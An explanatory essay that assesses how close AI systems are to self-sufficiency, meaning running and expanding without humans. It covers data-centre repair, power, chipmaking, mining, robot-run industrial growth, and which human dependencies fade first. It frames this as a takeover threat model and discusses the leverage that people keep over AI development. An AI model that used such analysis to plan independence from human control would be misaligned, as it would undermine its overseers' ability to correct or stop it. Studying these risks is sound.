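An AI system that could improve itself with little human direction might still depend on human infrastructure, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. Ajeya Cotra, who studies how AI may develop, has suggested self-sufficiency as a separate milestone, which AI systems would reach when they could keep running and expanding even if every human disappeared.

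To do that, they would have to repair data centres, generate electricity, make replacement chips, mine and refine the materials, and build the robots for all this work. Machines already do part of each job:

| Work | What machines already do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing data centres | Detect faults and restart programs | Replace chips, pumps and cables |
| Supplying power | Balance supply and demand | Repair lines, turbines and transformers |
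| Making chips | Carry wafers and run each process step | Service machines and trace defects |
| Mining | Drive trucks and trains at some large mines | Maintain equipment and open new sites |
| Building robots | Assemble parts in a few highly automated plants | Supply parts and deal with the unexpected |

Most of the remaining jobs involve irregular physical work. AI systems could plan this work and write the robots' software, but the robots would also need dexterity. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on programming a robot dog, it had to leave out a step that human teams had done in the original version, steering the dog with a handheld controller. Running a chip plant would be much harder. TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, and much of what they and ASML's service engineers know is tacit.

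A NASA study group considered a similar problem in 1980, when it designed a factory for the Moon that would copy itself from local materials. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) estimates that a 100-tonne factory could build a copy of itself in about a year, making 90% to 96% of the parts by weight. Earth would supply the rest, including ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics. The parts that an AI system needs most would therefore still come from Earth.

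Those parts would also limit growth. Suppose every new robot needs one advanced processor, and chipmakers can spare ten million a year. The number of robots could then grow by at most ten million a year, however many were already working. It could grow exponentially only if the robots also built chip plants.

### How fast could robot-run industry grow?

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a British research group, argue that industry could grow very fast once AI can do all mental work. AI would first direct human workers, which they think could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and factories run entirely by robots could double in number about once a year with today's physical technology. Later, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

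The number of robots is now growing much more slowly. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, reaching a billion would take about 62 years, compared with about eight if the number doubled every year. Most of today's robots are fixed arms that repeat one movement, so even a billion of them could not run an economy.

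Single industries have grown fast before. The United States built about 5,900 aircraft in 1939 and 96,000 in 1944, doubling output roughly every 15 months. But the industry grew by taking workers, metal and factories from civilian production, and a whole economy cannot expand by drawing resources from elsewhere.

Slow suppliers are another obstacle. The International Energy Agency found that new mines had taken more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production. AI could shorten exploration and planning, and a determined government could speed up permitting, but excavation and construction would still take time. So would making Zeiss's mirrors and ASML's machines. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate is more plausible for an economy that already makes all its own parts than for one in which robots are still learning to make them.

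### Which dependence fades first

Dependence on people is shrinking first in research engineering, and research judgement may follow within a few years. Office work could be automated nearly as quickly if the law and customers allow it. Automating data-centre maintenance would require better robots, but they would only need to handle a limited range of repairs. Chips and power will probably depend on people longest, since robots would have to replace workers at thousands of suppliers. This order is a judgement based on thin evidence, particularly for physical work.

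Part of the dependence on researchers turns into dependence on computing, because a laboratory can replace a departing researcher with more agents only if it has the chips to run them. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day through agents, and the top tenth more than $7,000, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days, that comes to at least $150,000 for the median researcher and $1.75 million for those in the top tenth.

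Automation also replaces many independent people with copies of a few models. If a laboratory finds that its main model is unsafe, it may have to withdraw thousands of agents on the same day. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem after the Hugging Face break-in, when it temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

Researchers who want to slow development have more influence now than they are likely to have later. If AI agents do most of the research in 2028, a walkout may delay a laboratory by only a few weeks. Workers at Samsung and SK Hynix would lose much less of their bargaining power, because every additional agent needs memory chips that their plants make.
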